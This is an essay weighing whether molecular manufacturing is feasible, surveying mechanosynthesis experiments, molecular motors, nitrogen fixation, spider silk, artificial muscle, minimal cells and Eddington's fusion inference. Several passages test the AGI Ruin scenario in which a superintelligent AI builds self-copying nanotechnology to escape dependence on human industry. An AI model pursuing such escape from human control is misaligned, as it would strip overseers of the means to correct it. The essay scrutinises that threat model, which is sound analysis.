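Yudkowsky's main example in *AGI Ruin* starts in the top row, with custom proteins from commercial suppliers. Once those proteins have to build something that no cell can make, the example needs a proof other than the one from biology.

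## What laboratories have built so far

Since about 1990, physicists and chemists have tried to place single atoms where they want them and to make machines out of single molecules. Their results are the best test of how much of what is physically possible has been built. Advocates of molecular manufacturing concentrated on diamond, which proved one of the hardest materials to work with.

### A tool for placing two carbon atoms

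Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started an informal project in 2000 that grew into the Nanofactory Collaboration. By 2010 it had 25 participants, nearly all theorists. They wanted to build a desktop factory that makes diamondoid products. They began with its most basic operation, adding carbon to a diamond surface by mechanosynthesis.

The proposed tool is a small cage of carbon and hydrogen with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. Two atoms of germanium or silicon join the pair to the cage. In a vacuum, an arm would lower the tool onto bare diamond until the pair bonded to the surface, then pull the tool away and leave the pair behind.

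When the tool pulls away, it might take the carbon pair with it. Freitas's patent, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, reports early simulations in which the pair had a lower energy on the tool than on the diamond, by about 26 *kT* at room temperature for the germanium version and 72 *kT* for the silicon version. Both tools were therefore better at removing carbon than at placing it. In five simulated withdrawals, the silicon tool took the pair away every time, and the germanium tool left it behind once.

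Even that one success may overstate how well the method would work in practice. Each simulation lasted a trillionth of a second. A real microscope pulls far more slowly, which would probably give the pair more time to settle where its energy is lowest. Heat also shook the carbon atoms on the germanium tool by up to 0.046 nanometres, close to the error of about 0.054 nanometres that could put the pair in the wrong place.

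A later simulation by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), gave a more favorable result. The germanium tool worked at up to room temperature and the silicon tool at 80 kelvin. The germanium tool also placed a second pair near the first, and a third in the gap between them. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the calculations took more than 100,000 hours of processor time. The germanium tool performed better in both studies, but their results differ on how reliably it releases a pair. No experiment could resolve the difference because nobody had made the tool.

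In 2007 the Collaboration finished simulating 65 reaction sequences for nine tools, including the reactions needed to make and recharge the tools. This partly answers Smalley's complaint that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, although the reactions were only simulated.

### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a critic of rigid machines, agreed to try the experiment at Nottingham. A British research council gave him £1.53 million over five years, starting in October 2008. After ten months his group had a few blurred images of a diamond surface and had not placed any carbon on it.

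Moriarty later explained that the project ran into trouble because sharp images were hard to get on diamond. Without them, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had landed. The microscope scans a surface with a very fine tip, and the last few atoms of the tip often shift. On silicon, an experimenter can repair the tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. A good diamond surface also takes much more work to prepare than a silicon one, which becomes clean and flat after a burst of heating to about 1,200 °C.

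None of these problems appeared in the simulations, which began with a perfect tool already in position over a perfect surface. The problems are also evidence against the idea that the remaining work is mostly thinking, since the group lost its ten months to preparing tips and surfaces.

The group moved to silicon. Neighbouring atoms on its surface form tilted pairs, with one atom higher than the other. *Toggling bistable atoms via mechanical switching of bond angle* (Sweetman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2011) reports that the group flipped the tilt back and forth by mechanical force alone. This produced a switch one atom wide but added nothing to the surface. Moriarty told a Foresight Institute conference in 2013 that diamond was still too difficult to image and prepare.

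### Atoms moved one at a time

Other groups had already moved atoms on easier materials. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across nickel at 4 kelvin. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they were moving atoms around more than building with them. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka pulled a single silicon atom out of a silicon surface and put one back, using only mechanical force. Freitas and Merkle wrote the next year that researchers had demonstrated mechanosynthesis, one of the two key abilities of an assembler. The other was the ability of a robot to build a copy of itself from ready-made parts.

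By 2008 a Japanese group led by Yoshiaki Sugimoto could swap atoms between a microscope tip and a surface at room temperature. They wrote the letters "Si" with twelve silicon atoms in about an hour and a half, or seven and a half minutes an atom. At that pace, a cube of diamond 100 nanometres wide would take one microscope about 2,500 years to build. Freitas and Merkle's plan therefore calls for millions of assembly lines working at once, but nobody has built two that work together.

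### Carbon on silicon

The strongest results so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that employs or has employed Freitas, Merkle and dozens of others. It deals with the unreliable tip by turning the microscope upside down, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Tall molecules stand on a flat piece of silicon, and each acts as a tip. A second piece of silicon hangs above them, and the building happens on its flat end. Every tip of a given type has the same chemical structure, and after one is used, the work can move to the next.

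The molecule is a cage of adamantane, the simplest diamondoid, with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs hold it upright, and it carries a pair of carbon atoms on top, under a protective iodine atom.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it to place carbon on silicon at 4 kelvin:

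1. Hydrogen covers the silicon and keeps it from reacting. A voltage pulse removes two hydrogen atoms and leaves two free bonds as a landing place.
2. A second pulse, away from the landing place, knocks the iodine off the tool and exposes the carbon.
3. The experimenters turn the voltage off and bring the two surfaces together, 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt. After each attempt they take an image to see whether the tool has changed.
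4. When the carbon bonds to the silicon and the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The pair tips over and fills the second free bond.
5. The experimenters move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The group drew an X with nine pairs and also made four-atom chains by adding pairs to carbon already on the surface. Their most complicated sequence builds two such chains side by side in four steps. The steps had success rates of 84 to 97 per cent, which together imply that about 70 per cent of attempts at the whole sequence would succeed.

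These numbers show that Smalley's sticky-fingers objection can be overcome for one tool and one surface, but they are still far from what manufacturing would need. At 93 per cent a step, only about one structure in 900 would complete a hundred steps without a mistake. The failure rate is also at least sixty times the ribosome's.

The choice of surface mattered as much as the tool. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on silicon without the hydrogen. It placed carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The group then replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size and, in one case,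 to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step.

In this work, theory correctly suggested that using a carbon atom in place of germanium would favour removal. But for the original tool, the bond that had to break was calculated to be about 1 per cent stronger than the one that had to hold, a difference too small to predict the outcome. Cowie and colleagues learned from experiment that the right bond nearly always breaks on a hydrogen-covered surface. A designer with better calculations might have known this in advance.

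The company has patented the method and keeps the underlying data private. It has also worked on silicon, with carbon lying along the surface, and has not reported building a block of diamond. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes Moriarty as doubting that a scheme worked out for one material would extend to all the others. Moving from silicon to diamond would be a good test of whether it can extend to another material.

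### Motors and arms made by chemists

Chemists have gone further with machines made in bulk by ordinary reactions in a flask. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the basic parts of these machines. Sauvage joined ring-shaped molecules like links in a chain. Stoddart threaded a ring onto an axle and made it shuttle between two positions, then used the same idea to build a lift that rises 0.7 nanometres.

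Feringa made a motor from two paddle-shaped halves joined by a double bond. Light twists the bond by half a turn, and the crowded halves then slip past each other into a position from which they cannot easily return. Repeating these two steps completes the rotation. Feringa's group later used a film containing many of these motors to turn a glass rod 10,000 times their size.

These motors need light, whereas the motors in cells run on chemical fuel. David Leigh's group at Manchester has built motors that also run on chemical fuel, speeding up a reaction and turning as it proceeds. In 2025 the group fixed them into a gel and showed that they can do work against a load. Their rotation wound the polymer strands around each other until the gel shrank to about 70 per cent of its original volume. A fuel of the opposite handedness turned the motors backwards and let the gel expand.

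Leigh's group has also made machines that handle other molecules. The one most like a ribosome, from 2013, is a ring threaded on a strand that carries three amino acids in a chosen order. The ring moves along the strand until an amino acid blocks its way, then removes that amino acid, adds it to a growing chain and moves on to the next. About 10¹⁸ of these machines working at once produced a few milligrams of the right product. Unlike messenger RNA, the strand can be used only once, because the ring removes the amino acids whose order specifies the product.

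In 2016 the group reported an arm that picks up a small molecule, swings it about 2 nanometres and puts it down, in response to changes in acidity. Between 79 and 85 per cent of the cargo arrived. A year later, a related machine was programmable in a modest sense, since it could make any of four products from the same ingredients, depending on the order in which the chemists switched its arm.

### Machines made of DNA and protein

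DNA is easier to design with than most molecules because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, hundreds of short strands fold a long one into a planned shape. In 2022, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich reported using it to build a rotary motor. An electric field pushes the motor's arm back and forth, and obstacles on the base are easier for the arm to pass in one direction than the other. Random motion supplies the rest of the movement, much as it does in ATP synthase.

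Takanori Harashima, Ryota Iino and colleagues in Japan reported a fast walking motor in 2025. It is a gold particle covered in DNA, which sticks to RNA on a surface. An enzyme cuts the RNA wherever the two have paired, so the particle rolls on towards fresh RNA. The team found that the particle spent most of its time waiting for the enzyme, and redesigned the motor to go faster without falling off early.

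Designed proteins are the first stage of Drexler's route, and his expectation that chemists could learn to design them has held up well. In 2022 David Baker's group in Seattle designed from scratch protein rings and axles that assembled themselves. Electron microscope images showed the axles in several positions within the rings, as expected of a rotating part, but the axles had no fuel and no preferred direction. In 2025 the group used AI design programs to make new enzymes that split a test molecule about as efficiently as a typical natural enzyme acts on its own target, though the test molecule was easy to split.

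A walking machine made with natural proteins has moved faster than the DNA particle. Chapin Korosec, Nancy Forde and colleagues covered a bead with the digestive enzyme trypsin, which cuts the protein track beneath it. In 2024 they reported speeds of up to 80 nanometres a second, a tenth of kinesin's speed.

| Artificial machine | Performance | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Feringa's motor | Up to 12 million turns a second, with enough light | ATP synthase: about 100 turns a second |
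| DNA origami motor | About 4 turns a second, with a torque of 10 piconewton-nanometres | ATP synthase: about 100 turns a second, with a torque of about 40 |
| DNA-covered particle | 30 nanometres a second for 3 thousandths of a millimetre | Kinesin: 800 nanometres a second for about 1 thousandth |
| Leigh's chain builder | One bond in about 12 hours | Bacterial ribosome: 10 to 20 bonds a second |
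| CBN's carbon tool | 3 to 16 failures per 100 steps | Ribosome: 0.001 to 0.1 errors per 100 steps |

The artificial motors come much closer to the performance of their natural counterparts than the artificial builders do. Feringa's motor is far faster than ATP synthase, although it makes no ATP and, under an ordinary lamp, is idle most of the time because it absorbs light too rarely. The DNA particle travels further than a single kinesin but destroys its track. Leigh's chain builder is more than 400,000 times slower than a ribosome. An assembler would need to build as well as move, and none of these machines makes parts for another.

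### Forecasts that came due

Forecasts for molecular manufacturing have been poor. In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's ballpark date in the mid-1990s had been 2015, and he himself guessed 2010 at the latest. The Nanofactory Collaboration's timetable called for mechanosynthesis, programmed assembly and mass assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. The Collaboration also hoped for diamondoid medical robots "perhaps by the 2020s". As of late 2026, mechanosynthesis exists only in an early form, on silicon.

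Mihail Roco, a senior nanotechnology adviser at the US National Science Foundation, predicted in 2006 that molecular systems would emerge after 2015 to 2020, perhaps with extraordinarily small computers and robots. He was partly right, since chemists built molecular machines in those years, but the tiny robots did not appear.

Missed dates show that people who knew the theory well underestimated how long it would take to turn a design into a device, usually by decades. They do not show that the machines are impossible. They are weaker evidence about how fast a superintelligence would build them, because the forecasters were mostly predicting the progress of human laboratories.

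The field's defenders can also point out that hardly anyone was doing the work. The Collaboration had only one experimental group, and it valued its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, or less than $4 million in all. Its timetable assumed ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year and a concentrated effort on diamond, but the Collaboration got neither.

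This is a fair excuse for the timetable, and events in Ottawa partly support it. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) describes a C$220 million project at CBN, including C$40 million of public money. That is roughly forty times what the Collaboration had spent by 2010, and the project produced the first reliable placement of carbon by a molecular tool.

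But the forecasts were inaccurate despite the funding. According to Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, the project was supposed to commercialize the technology in five years. In its announcement, the government promised atomically precise manufacturing "on a commercial scale", starting with anti-fraud security features. Seven years later, the company's largest published carbon pattern contained 18 atoms.

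## Biological functions that engineers have not reproduced

Artificial molecular motors have come close to natural ones within a few decades. Engineers have had less success reproducing how bean plants get fertiliser from the air, how spiders spin tough fibre without a furnace, how muscles work for a lifetime and how bacteria copy themselves, though all of these are common in nature.

An engineer can *copy* a biological system by building the same mechanism, or *bypass* it by reaching the same end in another way, as aircraft do by flying without flapping their wings. An engineer can also *borrow* the living system itself, as drug companies do when they use bacteria to make insulin. Someone who bypasses or borrows a mechanism may still not know how to build it.

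### Nitrogen from the air

Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, but plants cannot use the gas. A triple bond joins the two atoms in each molecule, and breaking it outright takes about 360 *kT*. Some microbes convert the gas to ammonia at ordinary temperatures with a two-part enzyme called nitrogenase. The smaller part carries a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms and passes electrons one at a time to the larger part, where the nitrogen picks up hydrogen. The enzyme splits about 16 ATP molecules for each nitrogen molecule it converts.

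Oxygen destroys the metal clusters in nitrogenase, the enzyme some bacteria use to fix nitrogen. Beans and other legumes house these bacteria in root nodules and feed them sugar. The plants also make leghemoglobin, a protein that protects the enzyme by keeping free oxygen scarce, as *Engineering Symbiotic Nitrogen Fixation for Agriculture* describes.

The German agricultural chemists Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed in the 1880s that legumes with nodules get nitrogen from the air. Chemists soon found a way to make nitrogen react without nitrogenase, the enzyme responsible. In the Haber–Bosch process, nitrogen and hydrogen react over an iron catalyst at about 450 °C and 200 atmospheres. The first factory opened in 1913, almost half a century before anyone got nitrogenase to work reliably outside a cell. The process now yields 200 million tons of fertiliser a year, according to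 *Predicting compatibility between ferredoxins and the Fe protein of nitrogenase*, and *Unlocking nitrogen regulation* attributes about 1.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to it.

Nitrogenase makes ammonia under milder conditions than the industrial process, but it doesn't save energy. It uses 8 ATP for each molecule of ammonia. At 40 to 60 kJ per mole of ATP, that comes to 320 to 480 kJ per mole of ammonia, and supplying the electrons takes more energy. An efficient ammonia factory uses about 480 kJ per mole in total.

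Chemists have also fixed nitrogen in mild conditions. In 2019 Yoshiaki Nishibayashi's group in Tokyo reported a molybdenum catalyst that makes ammonia from nitrogen and water at room temperature, producing more than 4,000 ammonia molecules per molybdenum atom. But the reaction consumes about 70 kilograms of samarium diiodide, a rare-earth salt, for each kilogram of ammonia, which makes it impractical for producing fertiliser.

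Crop scientists want cereals that fix their own nitrogen. Moving the genes for this between bacteria proved fairly easy. In 1972 Ray Dixon and John Postgate transferred them to *E. coli*, which then fixed nitrogen when it grew without oxygen. More than fifty years later, no cereal can fix its own nitrogen. Leaves produce oxygen all day, and oxygen disables the nitrogen-fixing enzyme, so many researchers aim to put the enzyme in mitochondria, which consume oxygen. The enzyme also needs ATP and iron–sulphur clusters, and *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* notes that mitochondria supply plenty of ATP and make their own clusters. Nobody has yet inserted genes into a plant's mitochondria, so the plant has to make each protein elsewhere in the cell and send it in, and the protein may misfold on the way.

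Okada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Use of translational fusions to express functional Klebsiella oxytoca dinitrogenase reductase*, tried this with the smaller part of the enzyme in a relative of tobacco. The protein works as a pair, and in earlier attempts single copies had formed useless clumps. The group joined two copies into one chain and added a helper protein, after which most of the protein dissolved. They kept the plants in the dark overnight to stop photosynthesis, extracted the protein without exposing it to air, and tested it with the larger part taken from bacteria. The combination had about 2 per cent of the activity of the fully bacterial enzyme. Loading the plant-made protein with iron–sulphur clusters in a test tube raised this to 8 per cent.

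A related protein from a different nitrogenase was inactive when extracted from the leaf, but performed as well as its bacterial counterpart after the same treatment. The fused protein also supported normal growth in *E. coli* that had the rest of the nitrogen-fixing genes. The protein's design is therefore probably sound, and the main problem is that the plant does not load the clusters or keep them intact. A separate problem is that one protein in the larger part of the enzyme breaks down in mitochondria. *Unlocking associative nitrogen fixation in Poaceae* reports that researchers have traced this breakdown to particular amino acids and found replacements that help.

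A marine alga fixes nitrogen in a compartment called the nitroplast, which descends from a bacterium that once lived inside the alga. This shows that a cell with mitochondria and chloroplasts, like a plant cell, can fix nitrogen. But *Nitrogen Use Efficiency in Agriculture* notes that the nitroplast has lost several essential genes, which makes it hard to establish in a crop.

### Spider silk

A spider's dragline, the thread it hangs from, is far tougher than steel because it stretches a long way before it breaks. The silk proteins, called spidroins, alternate between segments of the amino acid alanine and segments rich in glycine. The alanine segments pack into tiny crystals that line up along the thread, and the glycine-rich segments form a loose, stretchy tangle between them.

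The spider assembles this from a solution in water. *Diverging Liquid–Liquid Phase Separation Behavior of Different Recombinant Major Ampullate Spidroins* describes the process:

1. A gland stores the protein at concentrations of up to 50 per cent without letting it solidify.
2. The solution enters a narrowing duct, where potassium and phosphate replace sodium and chloride and start to push the protein out of solution.
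3. The acidity rises from pH 7.2 to 5.7. The ends of the proteins change shape and link into a continuous network.
4. The duct takes back water while the spider pulls on the thread, which aligns the molecules and turns them solid.

Farming spiders for silk is impractical because they eat each other. *Crosslinking, salt-induced aging, and secondary structure formation in Peptide-containing coacervates* explains why making silk protein in other organisms is also difficult. More than 60 per cent of the protein's amino acids are alanine and glycine, and most cells run short of the transfer RNAs that carry them. The chains are very long and tend to fall out of solution, and nobody fully understands how the spider's gland prevents this.

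In 2002 the Canadian company Nexia and the US Army spun fibres from spidroins, the proteins in spider silk, grown in mammal cells. The fibres were about as tough as natural dragline, but weaker. In 2017 a Swedish group led by Anna Rising and Jan Johansson imitated part of the spider's silk duct by squirting a small spidroin into an acidic bath. In 2021 Fuzhong Zhang's group in St Louis combined silk sequences with sequences from amyloids, proteins that stack into very stable fibrils. In 2023 researchers at Donghua University in Shanghai put a spider gene into silkworms, which then spun the fibres. *A Mini‐Spidroin Forms High‐Performance Artificial Spider Silk via Edge‐Cysteine–Locked β‐Sheet Assembly*, from January 2026, describes another small spidroin, strengthened with sulphur links at the edges of the crystals.

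| Fibre | Strength (megapascals) | Toughness (megajoules per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Garden spider's dragline | about 1,100 | about 160 |
| Kevlar | about 3,600 | about 50 |
| Acid-bath fibre, 2017 | 162 | 45 |
| Silk and amyloid hybrid, 2021 | 980 | 161 |
| Spider silk from silkworms, 2023 | 1,299 | 319 |
| Small protein with sulphur links, 2026 | 531 | 182 |

Three of the artificial fibres are therefore at least as tough as an ordinary spider's. The one from 2026 is half as strong as the spider's but makes up for it by stretching. The energy a fibre absorbs cannot exceed its strength multiplied by its stretch, so this one must stretch by at least a third before it snaps. The best artificial fibre came from silkworms, whose glands already store and spin a silk protein.

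Most artificial fibres fall short of these best results. *Biomimetic and Bioinspired Materials* gives typical strengths of 500 to 1,200 megapascals with a stretch of only 10 to 25 per cent, and attributes this to molecules that have not fully lined up. *Metastable dimeric intermediate drives native-like spidroin fibrillogenesis, while dehydration promotes cross-β transition*, from November 2026, still describes matching natural silk's structure and properties as "an unresolved challenge". X-ray studies of spidroins assembled in the laboratory have tended to find an amyloid-like arrangement rather than the one in natural silk. However, researchers have to dry the samples for these measurements, and the 2026 paper finds that drying promotes the amyloid-like form, so some of the difference may come from sample preparation.

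### Muscle

A muscle fibre contains overlapping filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin. When a nerve signal releases calcium inside the fibre, the heads of the myosin molecules grip the actin, pull it a few nanometres, let go when a new ATP molecule binds, and grip again. Vast numbers of heads pulling at different moments produce a smooth contraction. Blood brings in fuel and oxygen and carries off heat and waste. Stem cells beside the fibres repair damage, and exercise makes the muscle stronger.

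Muscle isn't impressive on any one measure. It shortens by about 20 per cent in normal use and pulls with at most 0.35 megapascals. Its peak power is roughly 300 watts per kilogram, and it turns about a quarter of the energy in food into work. Engineers have beaten each of these figures, often by a wide margin:

- Joseph McKibben's air muscle of the 1950s, a rubber tube in a braided sleeve, pulls harder than muscle when it inflates. It needs a supply of compressed air.
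- Wires of nitinol, a nickel–titanium alloy that returns to a set shape when heated, pull hundreds of times harder than muscle of the same thickness. They shorten by less than a tenth, turn only a few per cent of the heat into work, and have to cool before they can pull again.
- Rubber films that an electric field squeezes can more than double in length, as SRI International showed in 2000. They need thousands of volts, and a spark can puncture them.
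- Twisted and coiled fishing line, which Ray Baughman's group in Texas described in 2014, delivers 5,300 watts per kilogram when heated. Its efficiency is about 1 per cent.
- A magnetic polymer strip from UNIST in South Korea, reported in 2025, weighs 1.25 grams and can hold up 5 kilograms. It does about thirty times as much work as muscle for its volume, but it relies on heat and magnetic fields from outside.

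No artificial muscle yet combines good force, stretch, speed and efficiency with a long life. A human heart beats nearly three billion times in 75 years without stopping for maintenance. Some artificial muscles can repair themselves, but only in limited ways. Christoph Keplinger's group in Colorado introduced actuators in 2018 that use a liquid as insulation. The liquid flows back into place after a spark, but it would leak out if the pouch holding it tore.

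Fuel is also a serious obstacle. Fat holds about 37 megajoules per kilogram and a good lithium battery about 0.9. Even if muscle converts only a quarter of its fuel's energy into work and an electric motor converts nine-tenths, a kilogram of fat yields about eleven times as much work as a kilogram of battery. Muscle also needs fine blood vessels to deliver fuel and oxygen to every fibre, and nobody has built an equivalent for an artificial muscle.

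Using living tissue in machines has the same problem. In 2025 researchers at the University of Tokyo and Waseda University built an 18-centimetre robot hand that bends its fingers with bundles of lab-grown human muscle. The muscle tired after about ten minutes but recovered within an hour. Plastic actuators do not recover from fatigue in this way. However, the muscle had to stay in liquid, and the bundles have to be thin because they have no blood vessels.

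### A cell from separate parts

Researchers can make a minimal cell either by removing genes from a natural cell until only those it needs remain or by assembling one from purified molecules. These methods test very different abilities, although news reports sometimes call both synthetic life.

The J. Craig Venter Institute in California took the first approach. In 2010 its researchers made a copy of a bacterium's entire genome from chemicals and installed it in a living bacterium of a related species, which lost its own genome in the process. They then shrank the copy. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes the result, a cell called JCVI-syn3.0. It has 531,000 pairs of DNA letters and 473 genes, fewer than any cell in nature that can grow on its own, and it doubles in about three hours.

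The group's first design failed. It combined what biologists knew about each gene with early experiments in which a short piece of DNA inserted itself into the genome at random and disrupted one gene per cell. A gene seemed dispensable if the cell survived the disruption. The group deleted 440 such genes and tested the design in eight segments, each inside an otherwise complete genome. Seven segments gave no living cells, and cells with the eighth grew poorly.

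One general difficulty is that two genes can do the same essential job. A cell survives the loss of either gene but not both, so tests that disrupt one gene at a time make both look dispensable. In its better experiments, the group also found 229 genes that a cell can live without but needs to grow well. The group kept many of these genes and produced the working cell after three more rounds of design and testing.

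The group built the 2016 cell without knowing what 149 of its genes did. Ten years later, about 90 of the 452 protein-coding genes in the institute's minimal cell still have no known function, according to SynBioBeta, an industry site. The 2016 cell also divided into odd shapes and sizes. According to NIST, the US standards agency, researchers needed years to find the seven extra genes that correct this.

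Hutchison and colleagues compare the genome to a computer's operating system. Richard Jones objects to such comparisons in *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology*, because DNA is a physical molecule that random motion jostles like any other. JCVI-syn3.0 supports his objection, because its designers wrote the whole genome but still needed a living bacterium, with its ribosomes, membrane and enzymes, to make the genome do anything.

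*Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) described a self-copying system built from parts and fed only on small molecules as "now conceivable". Twenty years later, Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota came much closer to building one with SpudCell, described in Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026). The group filled a fatty membrane with DNA, 36 purified enzymes and other molecules. The resulting cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. Its genome has about 90,000 pairs of DNA letters on seven circles, according to the University of Minnesota.

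Cell division had delayed the field because nobody could reproduce how natural cells split, which is by rearranging an internal skeleton of protein fibres. Adamala came across a paper by the physicist Reinhard Lipowsky on proteins that crowd onto a membrane and bend it until it splits. After several tries, the method worked in SpudCell. It let the group bypass the hardest step, but it is slow and wastes energy.

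SpudCell cannot make ribosomes, and its genome has no genes for processing food. The researchers supply both needs with small bubbles that fuse with the cell and empty into it. The ribosomes come from *E. coli*. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that the cells falter after five divisions, when only about 30 per cent still have a complete genome. The genome consists of seven circles of DNA, so there are 35 chances to lose one over five divisions. If the cells lose each circle independently and at the same rate, a daughter cell receives any given circle about 97 per cent of the time.

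A cell that got no new ribosomes would have only a thirty-second of its original stock after five divisions. To make its own ribosomes, SpudCell would need genes for dozens of proteins and several long RNA strands, and these parts would have to assemble in the right order. The new ribosomes would then have to make the proteins for the next ones. Biochemists can reassemble natural ribosomes, but Aaron Engelhart, who worked on SpudCell, calls assembly from scratch "a whole field in and of itself".

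### What four hard cases can show

| Function | Copied | Bypassed | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing nitrogen in mild conditions | In a flask, at great expense | Haber–Bosch makes the ammonia, with heat and pressure | Bacteria on crops |
| Tough silk | In the best fibres, but without the spider's full process | Kevlar is stronger but less tough | Silkworms with a spider gene |
| Muscle | No | Electric motors | A robot hand with living muscle |
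| A self-reproducing cell | In part, with ribosomes from *E. coli* | No | Bacteria with synthetic genomes |

These cases are weak evidence of how often engineers fail to reproduce nature, because they were chosen for their difficulty. A list of successes would include the enzymes that copy DNA in forensic laboratories and the gene-editing tools that biologists took from bacteria. A fair estimate would require listing natural functions before knowing whether attempts to reproduce them had succeeded.

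Engineers have also tried harder to reproduce some functions than others, and cheap substitutes often removed the reason to try. Farmers who can buy fertiliser have little use for expensive wheat that makes its own, and robot builders can buy electric motors instead of developing artificial muscle. Synthetic cells compete with natural ones, which are nearly free. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Scientific American that many applications don't need a cell at all. His laboratory has made a water test that changes colour using only some of a cell's machinery.

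In most of these failures, engineers could make the central molecule, such as nitrogenase proteins, spidroins, myosin or whole genomes. They had much more trouble reproducing its natural surroundings, for example a nodule without free oxygen, a duct that changes the acidity at the right moment, a blood supply, or a cell full of working ribosomes. The existence proof applies to the molecule in those surroundings, so it doesn't show that the molecule would work without them.

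These cases give mixed evidence on whether the remaining work on molecular factories is mostly thinking. The first minimal genome drew on the published biology of its time and still failed, and better reasoning could not have revealed which genes can substitute for each other without experiments. But SpudCell divides because somebody noticed a useful idea in an existing paper. An AI that had read every paper might find many more such ideas, and could have found this one years earlier.

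### Needing several functions at once

Critics of the argument from cells can accept all these excuses and still object that a general manufacturing system could not pick only the easy functions. One commenter on bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* says the idea that an AI could use biotechnology or nanotechnology to make its own computer hardware without giant supply chains is "exactly the assertion people are asking for evidence of". A factory that runs and copies itself needs raw materials, strong parts, moving parts, fuel, repairs and a way to reproduce all of its own machinery. If an AI had an even chance of mastering each of four functions, and the chances were independent, it would master all four about 6 per cent of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since an AI that could master one function would be more likely to master the others, but the chance of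 mastering all four still can't exceed the chance of mastering the hardest.

Engineered substitutes for biological functions are also hard to combine into a self-sufficient system. The Haber–Bosch process works well for people because they have steel pressure vessels, natural gas and large factories. It is hard to run economically on a small scale and would not fit inside a microscopic machine. Conventional electric motors need mined copper. An AI that relied on these technologies would still depend on human industry, which the system in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is supposed to escape.

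The algae that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example give them a good answer. Some cyanobacteria, once called blue-green algae, live on sunlight, fix nitrogen, repair themselves and divide, all in one cell. They also protect nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, from the oxygen they produce, and some species do this by fixing nitrogen only at night. An AI that started with such a cell would not need to rebuild any of these functions, because they already work together.

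It would then have to add the functions the cell lacks without disrupting what it already does. Crop scientists are attempting a modest version of this by adding one enzyme that already works in bacteria to a plant that already grows well.

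## Stellar fusion: an existence proof that has not yet produced power

The sunlight that feeds cyanobacteria comes from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Nobody knew this in August 1920, when the astronomer Arthur Eddington addressed a scientific meeting in Cardiff. In *The Internal Constitution of the Stars* (1920), he argued that stars probably run on energy from inside atoms and that people might one day control it.

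### Eddington's inference

Most astronomers then thought that a star made its heat by slowly contracting under its own weight. Lord Kelvin had shown that contraction could have kept the Sun shining for only about 20 million years, and physicists had already dated rocks older than that. Eddington also tested the idea on Delta Cephei, a star that brightens and dims about every five days. If contraction supplied its heat, this period would shorten by 40 seconds a year. Records going back to 1785 showed a change of at most a tenth of a second a year, so some other source had to be making the star last about 400 times as long as contraction could.

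The chemist Francis Aston had just found that a helium atom weighs about 1 part in 120 less than the four hydrogen atoms that could form it. Eddington reasoned that the missing mass must be released as energy. At that ratio, turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases as much heat as burning 25,000 tonnes of coal. Rutherford was already breaking up atoms at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, and Eddington suggested that what was possible there "may not be too difficult in the sun".

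Eddington first used laboratory results as evidence about stars, then reasoned from stars to human technology. If stars do release this energy, he said, the dream of controlling it comes a little nearer, "for the well-being of the human race—or for its suicide". Rutherford gave his "moonshine" speech thirteen years later.

Eddington could not describe the reaction. *Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today* (2020), from the physicist Bernard Schutz's blog, points out that he spoke twelve years before the discovery of the neutron. He also warned his audience that the source of the heat was not known for certain. Although everyone had seen the Sun, recognising it as evidence that fusion was possible required a theory and careful measurements of atomic masses.

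Other physicists objected that stars were too cold for fusion. Two protons repel each other, and the barrier between them is several hundred times the thermal energy *kT* at the centre of the Sun, so heat alone would practically never carry one proton over it. Eddington answered in 1926 by telling these critics to go and find a hotter place. Within three years, physicists had used quantum theory to explain how protons can tunnel through the barrier without enough energy to climb it. An existence proof is most useful in a case like this, where the stars were shining even though a calculation had ruled out fusion, and the calculation turned out to have omitted tunnelling.

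### What the Sun proves and what it doesn't

The Sun proves that fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years. But it is a poor model for a power station because its fusion depends on its enormous size.

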